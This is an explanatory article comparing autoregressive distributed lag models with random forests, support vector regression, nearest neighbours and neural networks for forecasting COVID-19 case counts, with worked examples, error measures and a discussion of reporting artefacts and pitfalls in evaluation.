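# Comparing machine-learning and autoregressive distributed lag models for forecasting COVID-19 case counts

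## Case counts, forecasts and the claim that one kind of model is better

Forecasts of COVID-19 case counts estimate how many positive tests a health authority will report on a future day or in a future week. Scientists and officials wanted them for planning, and researchers built them with methods from econometrics, the statistical branch of economics, and from machine learning. The econometric method was the autoregressive distributed lag (ARDL) model, a linear regression of a series on its own earlier values and on current or earlier values of other series. The machine-learning methods included random forests, support vector regression, k-nearest neighbours and neural networks, which learn a prediction rule from examples and assume little about its shape beforehand.

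Many studies fitted several such models to one country's daily counts, held back the last part of the series and ranked the models by their errors on that part. The rankings disagreed between studies and sometimes within one study, although a reader could easily conclude from a single ranking that machine learning forecasts better than econometrics, or the reverse. *On the Implementation of the Artificial Neural Network Approach* compared a neural network with five simple time-series models on Pakistani data from 10 March to 3 July 2020. The network had the smallest errors for deaths and recoveries, but for confirmed cases its errors were larger than those of a moving-average model, a linear model that predicts from its own past errors.

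### What a reported case count measures

A reported case count is the number of positive tests that a health authority publishes for a day or a week. It leaves out infected people who never take a test or whose test comes back negative. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* estimated that about 6.5 million Americans had been infected by 18 April 2020, nine times the 721,245 confirmed cases, with a plausible range of three to twenty times. Incomplete testing accounted for an estimated 84% of the gap and inaccurate tests for the rest.

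The share of infections that appears in case counts changes over time, which is a bigger problem for a forecaster than a constant gap, since counts that were always a ninth of infections would still rise and fall with them. The evidence is unusually good for England, where the REACT-1 survey tested large random samples of the population about once a month from May 2020 to March 2022. Eales, Haw and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios over 23 months*, compared the survey with the official counts. They estimated that public testing picked up 28.3% of infections between May and December 2020, 57.6% in roughly the first half of 2021, and 33.8% between September 2021 and March 2022. The same number of infections would therefore have produced about twice as many recorded cases in the second period as in the first. The estimates assume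 that infected people test positive for the same average time throughout, which new variants and vaccination may well have altered, so part of the change could be an artefact. Wider testing explains another part, as the share rose in July 2020, when England opened testing to the whole community.

The share of infections that testing detected varied even more between countries than between periods. According to *Estimation of the fraction of COVID-19 infected people*, it ranged from 5% in Italy to 99% in Qatar up to early September 2020. The rules for what counted as a case also changed. *Omicron SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England during February 2022* reports that English figures began to include reinfections on 31 January 2022, and that positive home tests no longer needed laboratory confirmation. Nobody knows what share of people reported their home tests. In New York City, a survey described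 in *"Boosting" Surveillance for a More Impactful Public Health Response* suggested that about 1.8 million adults were infected between 1 January and 16 March 2022, while the health department received reports of 552,084 cases across all ages.

Reported counts also follow a weekly pattern that comes from how laboratories and offices work. In *Oscillations in U.S. COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality Data*, Bergman, Sella and colleagues (2020) found that the number of tests in New York City dipped every Sunday and peaked in midweek. When they divided tests and positive results each by its seven-day average, the two series moved together almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.96), and the share of tests that came back positive showed no clear weekly rhythm. Gallagher, Creswell and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and attribution of weekly periodic biases in global epidemiological time series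 data*, examined 200 countries and found that the most common pattern was under-reporting at weekends. In Israel, the dip fell on Friday and Saturday, the weekend there. They also found that British deaths had a strong weekly cycle when arranged by date of publication, but none when arranged by the date on the death certificate. This distortion is the least harmful to forecasting because it repeats, so a model that includes the count from a week earlier can reproduce it.

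Reporting backlogs do not recur on a regular schedule. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of San Antonio, in Bexar County, Texas, which on 16 July 2020 reported 4,810 cases at once after technical problems had delayed them over the previous two weeks. The paper also describes dips in the American curve around Thanksgiving and New Year, when health departments closed. A model fitted to such a series is fitted partly to a jump unrelated to transmission, and a model tested on it has a large error if it does not predict that jump.

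Health authorities also revise the case counts they have published, and the size of the problem depends on how they date a case. If they use the date of the report, a backlog appears as a spike on one day. If they use the date of the test, late cases are added to the correct day, but counts for the most recent days are always too low because many results have not arrived. *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays* gives an example from New York City. On 26 September 2020, the city's file showed 456 cases for 21 September and only 11 for 26 September, a steep apparent fall caused by reporting delays. *Bayesian imputation of COVID‐19 positive test counts for nowcasting under reporting lag* describes the same pattern in English local data, where the count for a given test date starts too low and rises over the following days. A series downloaded a year later no longer shows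 these low initial counts.

### Why the series grows, shrinks and changes course

Each infected person can infect others, so the number of new infections is roughly proportional to the number of existing ones, and a quantity that behaves in this way grows or shrinks exponentially. Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK*, write the number of infected people after $t$ days as

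$$I(t) = I_0\, e^{\gamma (R-1) t}$$

where $I_0$ is the number at the start, $\gamma$ is the rate at which people stop being infectious, and $R$ is the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Above 1 the epidemic grows and below 1 it shrinks. In March 2020 infections in Britain and several other European countries doubled every three days, which means growth of about 26% a day.

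In their worked example, $R$ is 2 without social distancing and 0.8 under lockdown. The exponent rises in proportion to 2 − 1 = 1 on each day without distancing and falls in proportion to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 on each day of lockdown, so each day without distancing takes five days of lockdown to undo.

Forecasting is easy while $R$ is constant. The logarithm of the count then follows a straight line, and, as *A simplified estimate of the effective reproduction number Rt* points out, an ordinary linear regression on the logarithm recovers the growth rate. Forecasting is harder when $R$ changes, because the relation between yesterday's count and tomorrow's can shift, and a model fitted before the shift keeps using the old relation. In England, this could have happened several times in 2021. The country went into lockdown on 6 January, met the Delta variant in April, lifted its last domestic legal restrictions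 on 19 July and was in the Omicron wave by the end of the year. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that American case forecasts generally did worst when counts were rising or falling fast.

### Forecasts and the lagged table

Every forecast has a forecast origin, the last day whose data the forecaster may use, and a horizon, the time from that day to the day being predicted. A forecast for Thursday made with data up to the preceding Monday has a horizon of three days. A point forecast is a single number, while a probabilistic forecast gives a range or a whole distribution. Teams that sent case forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the shared collection that Lopez and colleagues evaluated, had to supply seven quantiles, ranging from a value the count should fall below only 2.5% of the time to a value it should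 exceed only 2.5% of the time.

The simplest forecast is persistence, which predicts no change from the last observed value. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) explains that persistence is the best possible forecast for a random walk, a series whose daily changes are pure chance. Any model that beats it on such a series does so by luck. The Forecast Hub's baseline was a persistence forecast with a range around it based on the size of past changes.

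Most models that do more than this start from lags, which are earlier values of the series. Lag 1 is the count from the day before, and lag 7 is the count from the same weekday the previous week. For example, the eight invented daily counts 50, 60, 80, 100, 110, 130, 120 and 100 give a lagged table with six rows. Each row holds a count and the two counts before it, so the first two counts don't get rows of their own.

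| Day | Lag 2 | Lag 1 | Count to predict | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 60 | 80 | training |
| 4 | 60 | 80 | 100 | training |
| 5 | 80 | 100 | 110 | training |
| 6 | 100 | 110 | 130 | training |
| 7 | 110 | 130 | 120 | test |
| 8 | 130 | 120 | 100 | test |

The training data are the rows to which the researcher fits the model, and the test data are the rows kept back to check it. Four training rows are far too few for any serious purpose, but they are enough to see what happens. Least squares, the usual way of fitting a linear regression, gives

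$$\text{forecast} = 30.5 + 0.466 \times \text{lag 1} + 0.466 \times \text{lag 2}$$

and hence forecasts of 142 for day 7 and 147 for day 8. This is an autoregressive (AR) model, and lags of a second series, say the number of tests, would be further columns in the table and would turn it into an ARDL model.

A k-nearest-neighbours forecast uses the same training rows. With two neighbours, the rows whose lags are closest to day 7's lags of 130 and 110 are those for days 6 and 5. Their counts were 130 and 110, so the forecast is the average, 120. The same two rows are nearest for day 8, so that forecast is also 120. Persistence gives 130 for day 7 and 120 for day 8. All these forecasts have a horizon of one day, with the origin at day 6 for the day 7 forecasts and at day 7 for the day 8 forecasts.

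Nothing in the table is exclusive to econometrics or to machine learning. In *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods*, Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022) argue that the split between "statistical" and "machine learning" methods reflects research communities more than properties of the methods. Linear support vector regression is labelled machine learning, for example, while some versions of exponential smoothing, a classic statistical method that weights recent values most heavily, are not linear in any useful sense. They prefer to classify methods by questions with definite answers, such as whether a model is fitted to one series or many, and whether it forecasts a single value or a distribution.

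The labels still have some meaning. The handbook *Forecasting* (2020) notes that authors mostly speak of machine learning when a method does not specify in advance the equations that generate the data. Such methods need more data to find a pattern. *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (2019), which calls the split "often a bit artificial", compared both groups on 90 series and found that the statistical methods did better on short series and the machine-learning methods on longer ones. A study of one country in the summer of 2020 had perhaps a hundred daily values, so if the simpler model forecast better there, the short series may have been the reason.

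### Four measures of error

Let $y_t$ be the count on test day $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ the forecast for that day, $n$ the number of test days and $\bar{y}$ the average count over those days.

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |y_t - \hat{y}_t|$$

Mean absolute error is the average size of a miss, in cases.

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}$$

Root mean square error is also measured in cases, but it gives more weight to large misses because it squares each error before averaging. A miss of 40 cases adds as much to the sum of squares as sixteen misses of 10.

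$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left|\frac{y_t - \hat{y}_t}{y_t}\right|$$

Mean absolute percentage error takes each miss as a percentage of that day's count.

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n} (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} (y_t - \bar{y})^2}$$

R-squared is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than the test days' own average, and negative for anything worse.

On the two invented test days the measures come out as follows.

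| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | MAPE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 34.5 | 36.7 | 32.7% | −12.5 |
| Two nearest neighbours | 10.0 | 14.1 | 10.0% | −1.0 |
| Persistence | 15.0 | 15.8 | 14.2% | −1.5 |

R-squared is negative in every row because it measures the forecasts against the average of days 7 and 8, which nobody knew on day 6.

### The argument and its five premises

The error table alone does not show that machine learning forecasts pandemics better than linear regression. One model's lower test error supports a conclusion about its whole kind of model only with five further premises.

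1. The researchers entered both models with comparable inputs and comparable tuning, that is, equal care in choosing settings such as the number of neighbours.
2. Every forecast used only what was known at its origin.
3. The test data played no part in fitting the models or in choosing among them.
4. The study measured the errors on the same scale and against a simple baseline.
5. The gap between the models exceeds chance and would recur in other places and periods.

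Comparisons between forecasting models can be unfair in ways that are easy to miss. ARIMA, a widely used linear model, removes trends by working with the changes from one day to the next (differencing). Hewamalage and colleagues object to papers that treat this as a special ability of ARIMA, since anyone can difference the data before fitting a neural network. If only one of two models is fitted to differenced data, the comparison is partly a test of differencing. They also describe papers that rank models by mean absolute error after fitting the authors' own model to minimise absolute errors and all its rivals to minimise squared errors.

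New York's file of September 2020 shows why the second premise matters. A forecaster working on the 26th had a series that ended in 11 cases, whereas a researcher who repeats the forecast with the corrected figures starts from a far more accurate last value. Reinhart and colleagues therefore keep every published version of each series, so that researchers can run a model on the data available at the time.

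As for the third, the nearest-neighbours forecast above used two neighbours. With one neighbour, it would have predicted 130 for both days, with a mean absolute error of 20, which is worse than persistence. A researcher who tried both settings and reported the better one would have used the test days to choose the model.

Errors in case forecasts get larger as the epidemic grows. In the Pakistani study, the best RMSE was 24.00 for deaths and 733.92 for confirmed cases, but this difference doesn't show which was harder to forecast. Errors are easier to interpret when compared with a baseline. The linear regression's error was 34.5 cases, while repeating the previous day's count would have given an error of 15.

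The argument depends most on its fifth premise, and the invented series shows how easily that premise can fail. Suppose the counts on days 7 and 8 had been 150 and 170 instead of 120 and 100, so that the wave kept rising. The training rows and both fitted models would be unchanged, but the linear regression would now have a mean absolute error of 8.5, persistence 20, and the nearest neighbours 40. Which method had the lowest error depended on whether the epidemic happened to turn in the week the researcher kept for testing. Two days is an extremely short test period, but the final month of one country's data may also contain a single turn or none. Januschowski and colleagues ask authors to limit their conclusions to the data sets on which they tested the methods, so a study of one wave in one country should draw conclusions only about that wave.

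## How an autoregressive distributed lag model forecasts

If $y_t$ is the reported case count on day $t$ and $x_t$ is the second series, the equation of an ARDL model is

$$y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + \beta_0 x_t + \beta_1 x_{t-1} + \dots + \beta_q x_{t-q} + u_t$$

where $c$ is a constant and $u_t$ is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained. Econometricians write ARDL(p, q) for a model with $p$ lags of $y$ and $q$ lags of $x$. The coefficient $\phi_1$ is the number of cases that the model adds to today's count for each extra case yesterday, with the other inputs unchanged. The coefficient $\beta_3$ is the number it adds for each extra unit of $x$ three days ago. The "distributed lag" in the name refers to the $\beta$ terms, which spread the effect of $x$ over several days.

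Suppose $x$ is an index of how often people search online for COVID-19 symptoms, and the fitted model is

$$y_t = 50 + 0.8\,y_{t-1} + 4\,x_{t-7}$$

This is an ARDL(1, 7) in which the coefficients on the same-day value of $x$ and its first six lags are zero. If the index stays at 100 and today's count is 1,000, the forecast is 50 + 800 + 400 = 1,250 for tomorrow and 50 + 1,000 + 400 = 1,450 for the day after. The forecasts then rise by less each day and approach 2,250, the only count for which the next day's forecast is the same (50 + 1,800 + 400 = 2,250).

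A one-point rise in the index adds 4 cases a week later, which is its short-run effect. If the index stays a point higher, the next day's count is 7.2 cases higher than it would have been, with 4 coming from the index and 3.2 (80% of 4) from the previous day's increase. The increase keeps growing towards 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20 cases, which is the long-run effect, or long-run multiplier.

### Fitting the model and choosing its lags

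Least squares finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors in the training rows. Each row contains the true count from the day before, so the coefficients are fitted to forecast one day ahead.

Another lag never makes the fit to the training rows worse, but the same rows then have to determine one more coefficient, and all the estimates become less precise. Information criteria set a price on each coefficient. The two that Kripfganz and Schneider (2023), in *ardl*, a guide to software for these models, describe are the Akaike and Bayesian criteria:

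$$\text{AIC} = -2\ln L + 2K \qquad\qquad \text{BIC} = -2\ln L + K\ln T$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood, which is higher when the model fits better, $K$ is the number of coefficients and $T$ is the number of training rows. The researcher fits every combination of lags up to some maximum and keeps the one with the lowest score. A model with seven lags cannot use the first seven days, so every candidate has to leave those days out for the scores to be comparable. With one to seven lags of cases and zero to seven lags of each other series, the number of models rises from 56 with one other series to 229,376 with five.

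Some researchers use adjusted R-squared instead, which is R-squared with a small deduction for each coefficient. Others drop insignificant terms, usually those whose t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) lies between about −2 and 2. These rules differ mostly in how strict they are. For a model with 100 training rows, a tenth coefficient survives only if it reduces the sum of squared errors by at least this much:

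| Rule | Reduction needed |
|---|---|
| Adjusted R-squared | 1.1% |
| AIC | 2.0% |
| Significance at the 5% level | 4.2% |
| BIC | 4.5% |

When the purpose is forecasting, there is a decent case for being lenient about which variables to keep. The textbook chapter *Selecting predictors* recommends the AIC and its relatives over the BIC. Given enough data, the BIC finds the true model, but real data rarely have one, and even the true model may forecast badly if its coefficients are imprecise. In *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021) studied forecasts that depend on variables with unknown future values, including cases where the relationship breaks just before or during the forecast. They found that a variable was worth keeping if its noncentrality, roughly its expected t-statistic, was above 1, which is half the usual cut-off. However, they also found that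 keeping an irrelevant variable can make forecasts worse if its level shifts. The level of a search index could easily shift. If news of a variant raised the index by 50 points, the example model would add 200 cases to its forecast for a week later, even if infections had not risen.

### AR, ARIMA and vector autoregressive models

Without the $x$ terms, an ARDL model is an AR model. An ARIMA model also uses only the series' own history, but after any differencing it adds past forecast errors as inputs. ARIMA can be combined with $x$ terms. For example, OTexts' *Lagged predictors* regresses insurance quotations on current and past advertising and fits an ARIMA model to the regression errors.

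A vector autoregression (VAR) has one equation for each series, and each equation contains lags of all the series, so it forecasts $x$ as well as $y$. *Vector Autoregression for Forecasting the Number of COVID-19 Cases* (Latorre, Nakamura and colleagues, 2023) fitted VARs with eight lags to daily cases in the Philippine capital region, an index of people's movements and, in one version, Google searches about COVID-19. For the version with searches, the AIC favoured eight lags and the BIC two. The researchers chose eight because it covered the weekly cycle and the minimum incubation period.

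The ARDL model is simpler than a VAR because it has a single equation. A single equation is appropriate when $y$ does not influence $x$ on the same day. Kripfganz and Schneider note that a VAR can be better for forecasts several steps ahead, since it models the feedback from $y$ to the other series. This feedback is probably strong for symptom searches, because people search for symptoms after reading news of high case counts.

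### Long-run relations and the bounds test

Econometricians developed ARDL models mainly to study relations between series, such as wages and productivity, that drift apart for a while and move together over longer periods. Subtracting yesterday's count from both sides of the example separates the two kinds of movement:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = -0.2\,(y_{t-1} - 250 - 20\,x_{t-7})$$

The bracket is the distance between yesterday's count and the long-run level for that value of the index, 250 + 20 × 100 = 2,250. Each day the count closes a fifth of the gap. This is the error-correction form. It is the same model with its terms rearranged, and it gives the same forecasts. In the general case, with $\alpha$ for the share of the gap closed each day and $\theta$ for the long-run effect,

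$$\alpha = 1 - (\phi_1 + \dots + \phi_p) \qquad\qquad \theta = \frac{\beta_0 + \dots + \beta_q}{\alpha}$$

Testing whether such a relation exists is complicated because the usual critical values are wrong when the series are not stationary. A stationary series fluctuates around a fixed level or trend, whereas a series that is integrated of order one, such as a random walk, has no level to return to, and only its daily changes are stationary. Older tests required researchers to establish first which kind of series they had. Pesaran, Shin and Smith (2001), in *Bounds Testing Approaches to the Analysis of Level Relationships*, devised a test that avoids this step and applied it to the British Treasury's earnings equation, because it was unclear which kind some of its variables were.

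For the bounds test, the researcher regresses the daily change in $y$ on the previous day's levels of $y$ and $x$ and on recent changes in both. An F-statistic measures how much worse the fit becomes without the two levels. With one $x$, a constant and no trend, the 5% critical value is 4.94 if $x$ is stationary and 5.73 if it is integrated. An F-statistic above 5.73 is evidence that the levels matter in either case, one below 4.94 is not, and one in between is inconclusive. The F-statistic can also be high when $y$ depends only on its own past, so Kripfganz and Schneider require two further tests, on the coefficient of the lagged $y$ and on $\theta$, before concluding that there is a long-run relation.

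Epidemic data fit the test's assumptions badly. Pesaran and colleagues exclude explosive series, but infections in Britain grew by about 26% a day in March 2020, which corresponds to a lag coefficient of 1.26 and an $\alpha$ of −0.26. A count growing this way moves away from any long-run level. The test also assumes no feedback from the level of $y$ to $x$, but there probably is some when $x$ measures symptom searches.

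Even if the assumptions hold, a long-run relation may be of little use for forecasting next week's count. If $\alpha$ were 0.02, a long series could show the relation clearly, but the gap would shrink by only 13% in seven days.

### Why a good fit says little about forecasting

A high R-squared is easy to get on a series with a trend. If a count rises by 50 every day for 100 days, a persistence forecast has an R-squared of 0.999, although it is 50 cases too low each time. This is because R-squared compares the errors with the spread of the counts around their average, and a trend makes that spread large.

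Trends can also make unrelated series look connected, a problem called spurious regression. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 values long, and regressed one on the other. In about three-quarters of 100 trials, the standard 5% test showed a false significant relation. With five unrelated random walks as inputs, the figure was 96%, and the average adjusted R-squared was 0.59. False findings largely disappeared when they used changes instead of levels. They also cite a regression of British consumption on two other economic series between 1947 and 1962, with an adjusted R-squared of 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes. Giles (2015), in *Illustrating spurious regressions*, points out that a longer sample makes the problem worse.

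An ARDL model is partly protected against spurious regression because a lag of $y$ absorbs much of the wandering. Ventosa-Santaulària, Vera-Valdés and Martínez-Olmos (2016) tested this protection in *A comment on 'resolving spurious regressions and serially correlated errors'*. They regressed one simulated series on its own first lag and the same-day value of an unrelated series, which is an ARDL(1, 0). For random walks without a trend, the usual 5% test gave a false positive about 17% of the time. They then simulated series with trends that both switched from falling to rising halfway through, and the false positive rate was 100% at every sample length from 100 to 1,000. Using the changes in each series instead of its levels reduced the rate to between 30% and 35%.

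This last case resembles a pandemic, in which a lockdown or a new variant can reverse the trend in many series at about the same time. A significant coefficient on mobility or searches in a single wave is therefore weak evidence that the variable helps predict future cases.

The Philippine study shows that statistical significance and forecast accuracy can be only loosely related. Latorre and colleagues tested whether past searches improved predictions of cases and compared their two models' forecasts over three eight-day periods. The p-values come from the model that included searches.

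| Forecast period | p-value for searches | MAPE without searches | MAPE with searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–18 August 2021 | not significant | 15.9% | higher than 15.9% |
| 15–22 September 2021 | 0.001 | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| 28 January – 4 February 2022 | 0.003 | 74.2% | 21.4% |

Adding searches barely improved accuracy in September, although the evidence for them was strong. In the Omicron period, they improved it greatly, although the evidence was slightly weaker. The p-value would have been a poor guide to how much searches helped in these periods. Three periods of eight days are too few to say whether searches help in general.

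### When the forecast needs future values of x

The example model uses the search index from seven days earlier, so at the forecast origin the forecaster already has every value of $x$ needed for the next seven days. The forecast for day eight is the first to need a value that does not exist yet.

Suppose the model used the same-day search index instead: $y_t = 50 + 0.8\,y_{t-1} + 4\,x_t$. To forecast tomorrow's cases, the forecaster would first have to predict tomorrow's index. If they predicted 100 for every day of the week and the index was actually 110, the case forecast would be 40 too low on the first day and 158 too low on the seventh, even if the equation were perfect. Giles (2013) notes that forecasters often predict the inputs with simple ARIMA models, and that this step can be a major source of error.

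The alternative is to assume a future path for $x$. OTexts does this in its insurance example, where the forecasts assume that the company will spend 8 units a month on advertising. This is reasonable because the company sets its own advertising budget. A government might likewise use conditional forecasts to compare restrictions, but nobody controls the number of symptom searches.

Textbooks such as *Forecasting with regression* distinguish ex-ante forecasts, which use only data available at the forecast origin, from ex-post forecasts, which use later values of the inputs. A researcher with a complete data set can produce an ex-post forecast by accident, by leaving the true same-day $x$ in the test rows. The error then measures how well the equation would forecast if next week's searches were already known. If a rival model in the same table uses only past data, the comparison unfairly favours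 the ARDL model, and the second of the five premises fails.

### Iterated and direct forecasts

The forecast of 1,450 for the second day used the forecast of 1,250 for the first. Repeating this step up to the required day gives an iterated forecast, which is 1,988 for day seven in the example. A direct forecast instead uses a separate regression for each horizon. To forecast the count seven days ahead, the researcher would regress the count on day $t+7$ on the values available on day $t$, so forecasting every day of the week would take seven regressions. The direct method never needs future values of $x$, because each regression relates a future count to present and past inputs.

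Iterating the forecast compounds errors in the coefficients. If the true coefficient on yesterday's count is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.85, the forecast is 50 cases too high on day one and 371 too high on day seven. A direct regression fits the seven-day relationship in one step, but it needs a new set of coefficients for every horizon, estimated using slightly fewer rows of data as the horizon lengthens.

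Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) explain in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* that iterated forecasts are more efficient if the one-step model is correct, but direct forecasts are more robust if it is not. They compared the two on 170 monthly American economic series from 1959 to 2002. Iterated forecasts were usually more accurate, especially when the models could have many lags, and their advantage grew with the horizon. Theory and simulations by Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, also favour iteration in small samples and at long horizons, and suggest that direct forecasts may be better when the model misrepresents how the series evolves.

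A COVID-19 series from one country is short, which favours iteration. But its dynamics change, so a one-step model is almost certainly wrong somewhere, which favours the direct method. The only way to settle this is to try both. The better strategy may also depend on the type of model. Green, Day and Abdallah (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, show that for linear models neither strategy is inherently more limited in the relations it can represent, while for nonlinear models either can be more limited. The handbook *Forecasting* recommends choosing the strategy as part of model selection. If a study iterates its ARDL model but fits its neural network directly to each horizon, a difference in their errors could come from the strategy rather than the model.

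### Logarithms, turning points and drifting coefficients

In the example, ten more points on the search index add 40 cases a week later, whether the country is reporting 100 cases a day or 10,000. This is implausible for an epidemic, where most influences change the growth rate. Modelling the logarithm of the count solves the problem, because adding to a logarithm multiplies the count. A coefficient of 0.01 on the index then means that each extra point raises the count by about 1%. Growth of 26% a day becomes a constant daily increase of 0.23 in the logarithm, which a linear model can represent.

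Logarithms also change how much each day affects the fit. Least squares on raw counts mostly fits the peak, where the errors are largest, while on logarithms a 10% error has the same weight at 100 cases as at 10,000. One drawback is that zero has no logarithm, so researchers often add 1 to every count. Another is that converting a forecast back to cases gives the median, which is lower than the average. If the errors in the logarithm are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average is about 4.6% higher than the median.

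The greater danger is that growth stops. Suppose a count has been doubling every three days and has reached 1,000. A model that extends the straight-line trend in the count's logarithm forecasts 5,040 a week later, while one that adds the latest daily rise of 206 each day forecasts 2,444. If the count stays at 1,000, the logarithmic model's error is almost three times as large.

A linear model can predict a turn in case counts if $x$ changes before the counts do. Suppose that in the original example the search index falls from 100 to 50 on the day of the forecast and stays there. The model still predicts rising counts for six days, up to 1,922, and then a fall to 1,788 on day seven, when the lower index enters the equation. An AR model can respond only after the counts have changed. The early warning is useful only if the lag is still seven days and each index point still corresponds to 4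 cases. Latorre and colleagues' larger model included two possible leading indicators, but in September 2021 it still predicted a peak earlier than the actual one.

Coefficients can drift even when behaviour and transmission stay the same. If testing began to detect twice the share of infections, as roughly happened in England in early 2021, every count in the example would double. The constant would rise to 100, the coefficient on the index to 8, and the long-run level for an index of 100 from 2,250 to 4,500. Forecasts from a model fitted to the earlier months would keep moving back towards 2,250. Refitting on recent data would eventually correct this, and Latorre and colleagues dropped the first months of 2021 before forecasting the Omicron period. But a short window leaves few rows for estimating each coefficient, and in the first days after a change almost all the rows still predate it.

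## How random forests, support vector regression, nearest neighbours and neural networks forecast

An ARDL model gives each lag a single coefficient, whether counts are high or low, rising or falling. The four machine-learning methods can use the same lags as inputs, but they let the effect of a lag depend on its own size and on the other lags. The invented series of eight daily counts illustrates how they work. In its four training rows, the lags (50, 60), (60, 80), (80, 100) and (100, 110) were followed by counts of 80, 100, 110 and 130. The forecast for day 7 uses lags of 110 and 130.

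### Random forests

A regression tree uses thresholds on the lags to split the training rows into groups, and it forecasts the average count in the group where a new row falls. The algorithm picks the threshold that makes the counts within each group most alike. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) explains that the candidates are usually the midpoints between neighbouring values. For lag 1, these are 70, 90 and 105. The squared deviations from the group averages add up to 467 for a split at 70, 400 at 90 and 467 at 105, so the tree splits at 90. It forecasts 90 cases after a day with fewer than 90 cases and 120 after any other day, so its forecast for day 7 is 120. If the algorithm keeps splitting until every group holds one row, the forecast for day 7 is 130.

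A single tree can change a lot when a few rows change. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, therefore averaged many trees:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} T_b(x)$$

Here $x$ is the row of lags, $B$ is the number of trees and $T_b$ is the forecast of tree $b$. Each tree is trained on its own bootstrap sample, which has as many rows as the training data but is drawn at random with replacement, so some rows appear more than once and others not at all. At each split, the algorithm considers only a few randomly chosen inputs. With four rows, 32% of bootstrap samples miss the row for day 6, and a fully grown tree trained on one of those samples forecasts 110 or less for day 7. The average forecast over a very large number of fully grown trees, including those whose samples contain day 6, is 123.

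Averaging helps most when the trees make different mistakes. Breiman showed that, if the trees are right on average, the forest's mean squared error is at most the average tree's mean squared error multiplied by the correlation between different trees' errors. For house prices in Boston, the average tree had an error of 26.3, the correlation was 0.45 and the forest's error was 11.6.

The main settings are the number of inputs considered at each split and the smallest group that the algorithm may split. The number of trees only has to be large enough, since adding more does not cause overfitting. Breiman used 100 trees for regression and did not split groups of fewer than five rows. Under that rule, a tree fitted to the four invented rows would have no splits and forecast 105 every day.

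Breiman's theory assumes independent rows, but neighbouring rows of a lagged table share most of their values. *A Simple and Effective Random Forest Modelling for Nonlinear Time Series Data* (2025) objects that the bootstrap disrupts the order of the series. Each row keeps its own lags, so this matters less than it may seem. More seriously, a bootstrap sample usually contains near-copies of the rows it leaves out, so the trees differ less than they would with independent rows. *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) uses a block bootstrap, which draws runs of consecutive rows instead of single ones.

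### Support vector regression

Support vector regression ignores small errors. The researcher sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and an error of $e$ cases costs

$$|e|_\varepsilon = \max(0,\ |e| - \varepsilon)$$

In support vector regression with a tolerance of 10 cases, an error of 8 adds nothing to the loss and an error of 25 adds 15. Under least squares they would add 64 and 625. Large errors therefore count for much less in support vector regression, which is useful when a reporting backlog puts thousands of old cases on one day.

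In the linear version that Smola and Schölkopf (2004), in *A tutorial on support vector regression*, describe first, the fit minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i} |y_i - w\cdot x_i - b|_\varepsilon$$

where $w$ holds the coefficients on the lags and $b$ is a constant. The first term favours small coefficients, and hence forecasts that vary little. The cost parameter $C$ sets the price of errors, so a high value makes the model follow the training rows more closely.

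The nonlinear version forecasts from the similarity between the new row and each training row:

$$\hat{y}(x) = b + \sum_{i} a_i\, k(x_i, x) \qquad\qquad k(x_i, x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The radial kernel $k$ equals 1 for identical lags and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly it falls. With a width of 20, the lags for day 7 have a similarity of 0.54 to those for day 6 and 0.00002 to those for day 3, so the day 3 row has practically no influence. Fitting sets the weights $a_i$, and rows with errors well within the tolerance get a weight of zero. The remaining rows are the support vectors.

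A poor choice of $C$ can ruin this method's forecasts. The weights add up to zero, and each must lie between $-C$ and $C$. With 100 training rows and $C$ at 1, a common software default, the forecast must stay within 50 cases of $b$. For raw counts in the thousands, this is almost a flat line, so a study that used the default would probably rank support vector regression last.

### Nearest neighbours

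The nearest-neighbours method has no equation to fit. As *Time Series Forecasting with KNN in R* explains, it simply stores the training rows until a forecast is due. With the usual Euclidean distance, the two steps of finding neighbours and averaging their counts are

$$d(x, x_i) = \sqrt{\sum_j (x_j - x_{ij})^2} \qquad\qquad \hat{y}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} y_i$$

where $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest rows. A single neighbour passes on whatever was peculiar about one day, while too many blur the differences between days. With all four invented rows as neighbours, the forecast is 105 for any lags. A common rule of thumb is the square root of the number of training rows, or about 10 neighbours for 100 rows.

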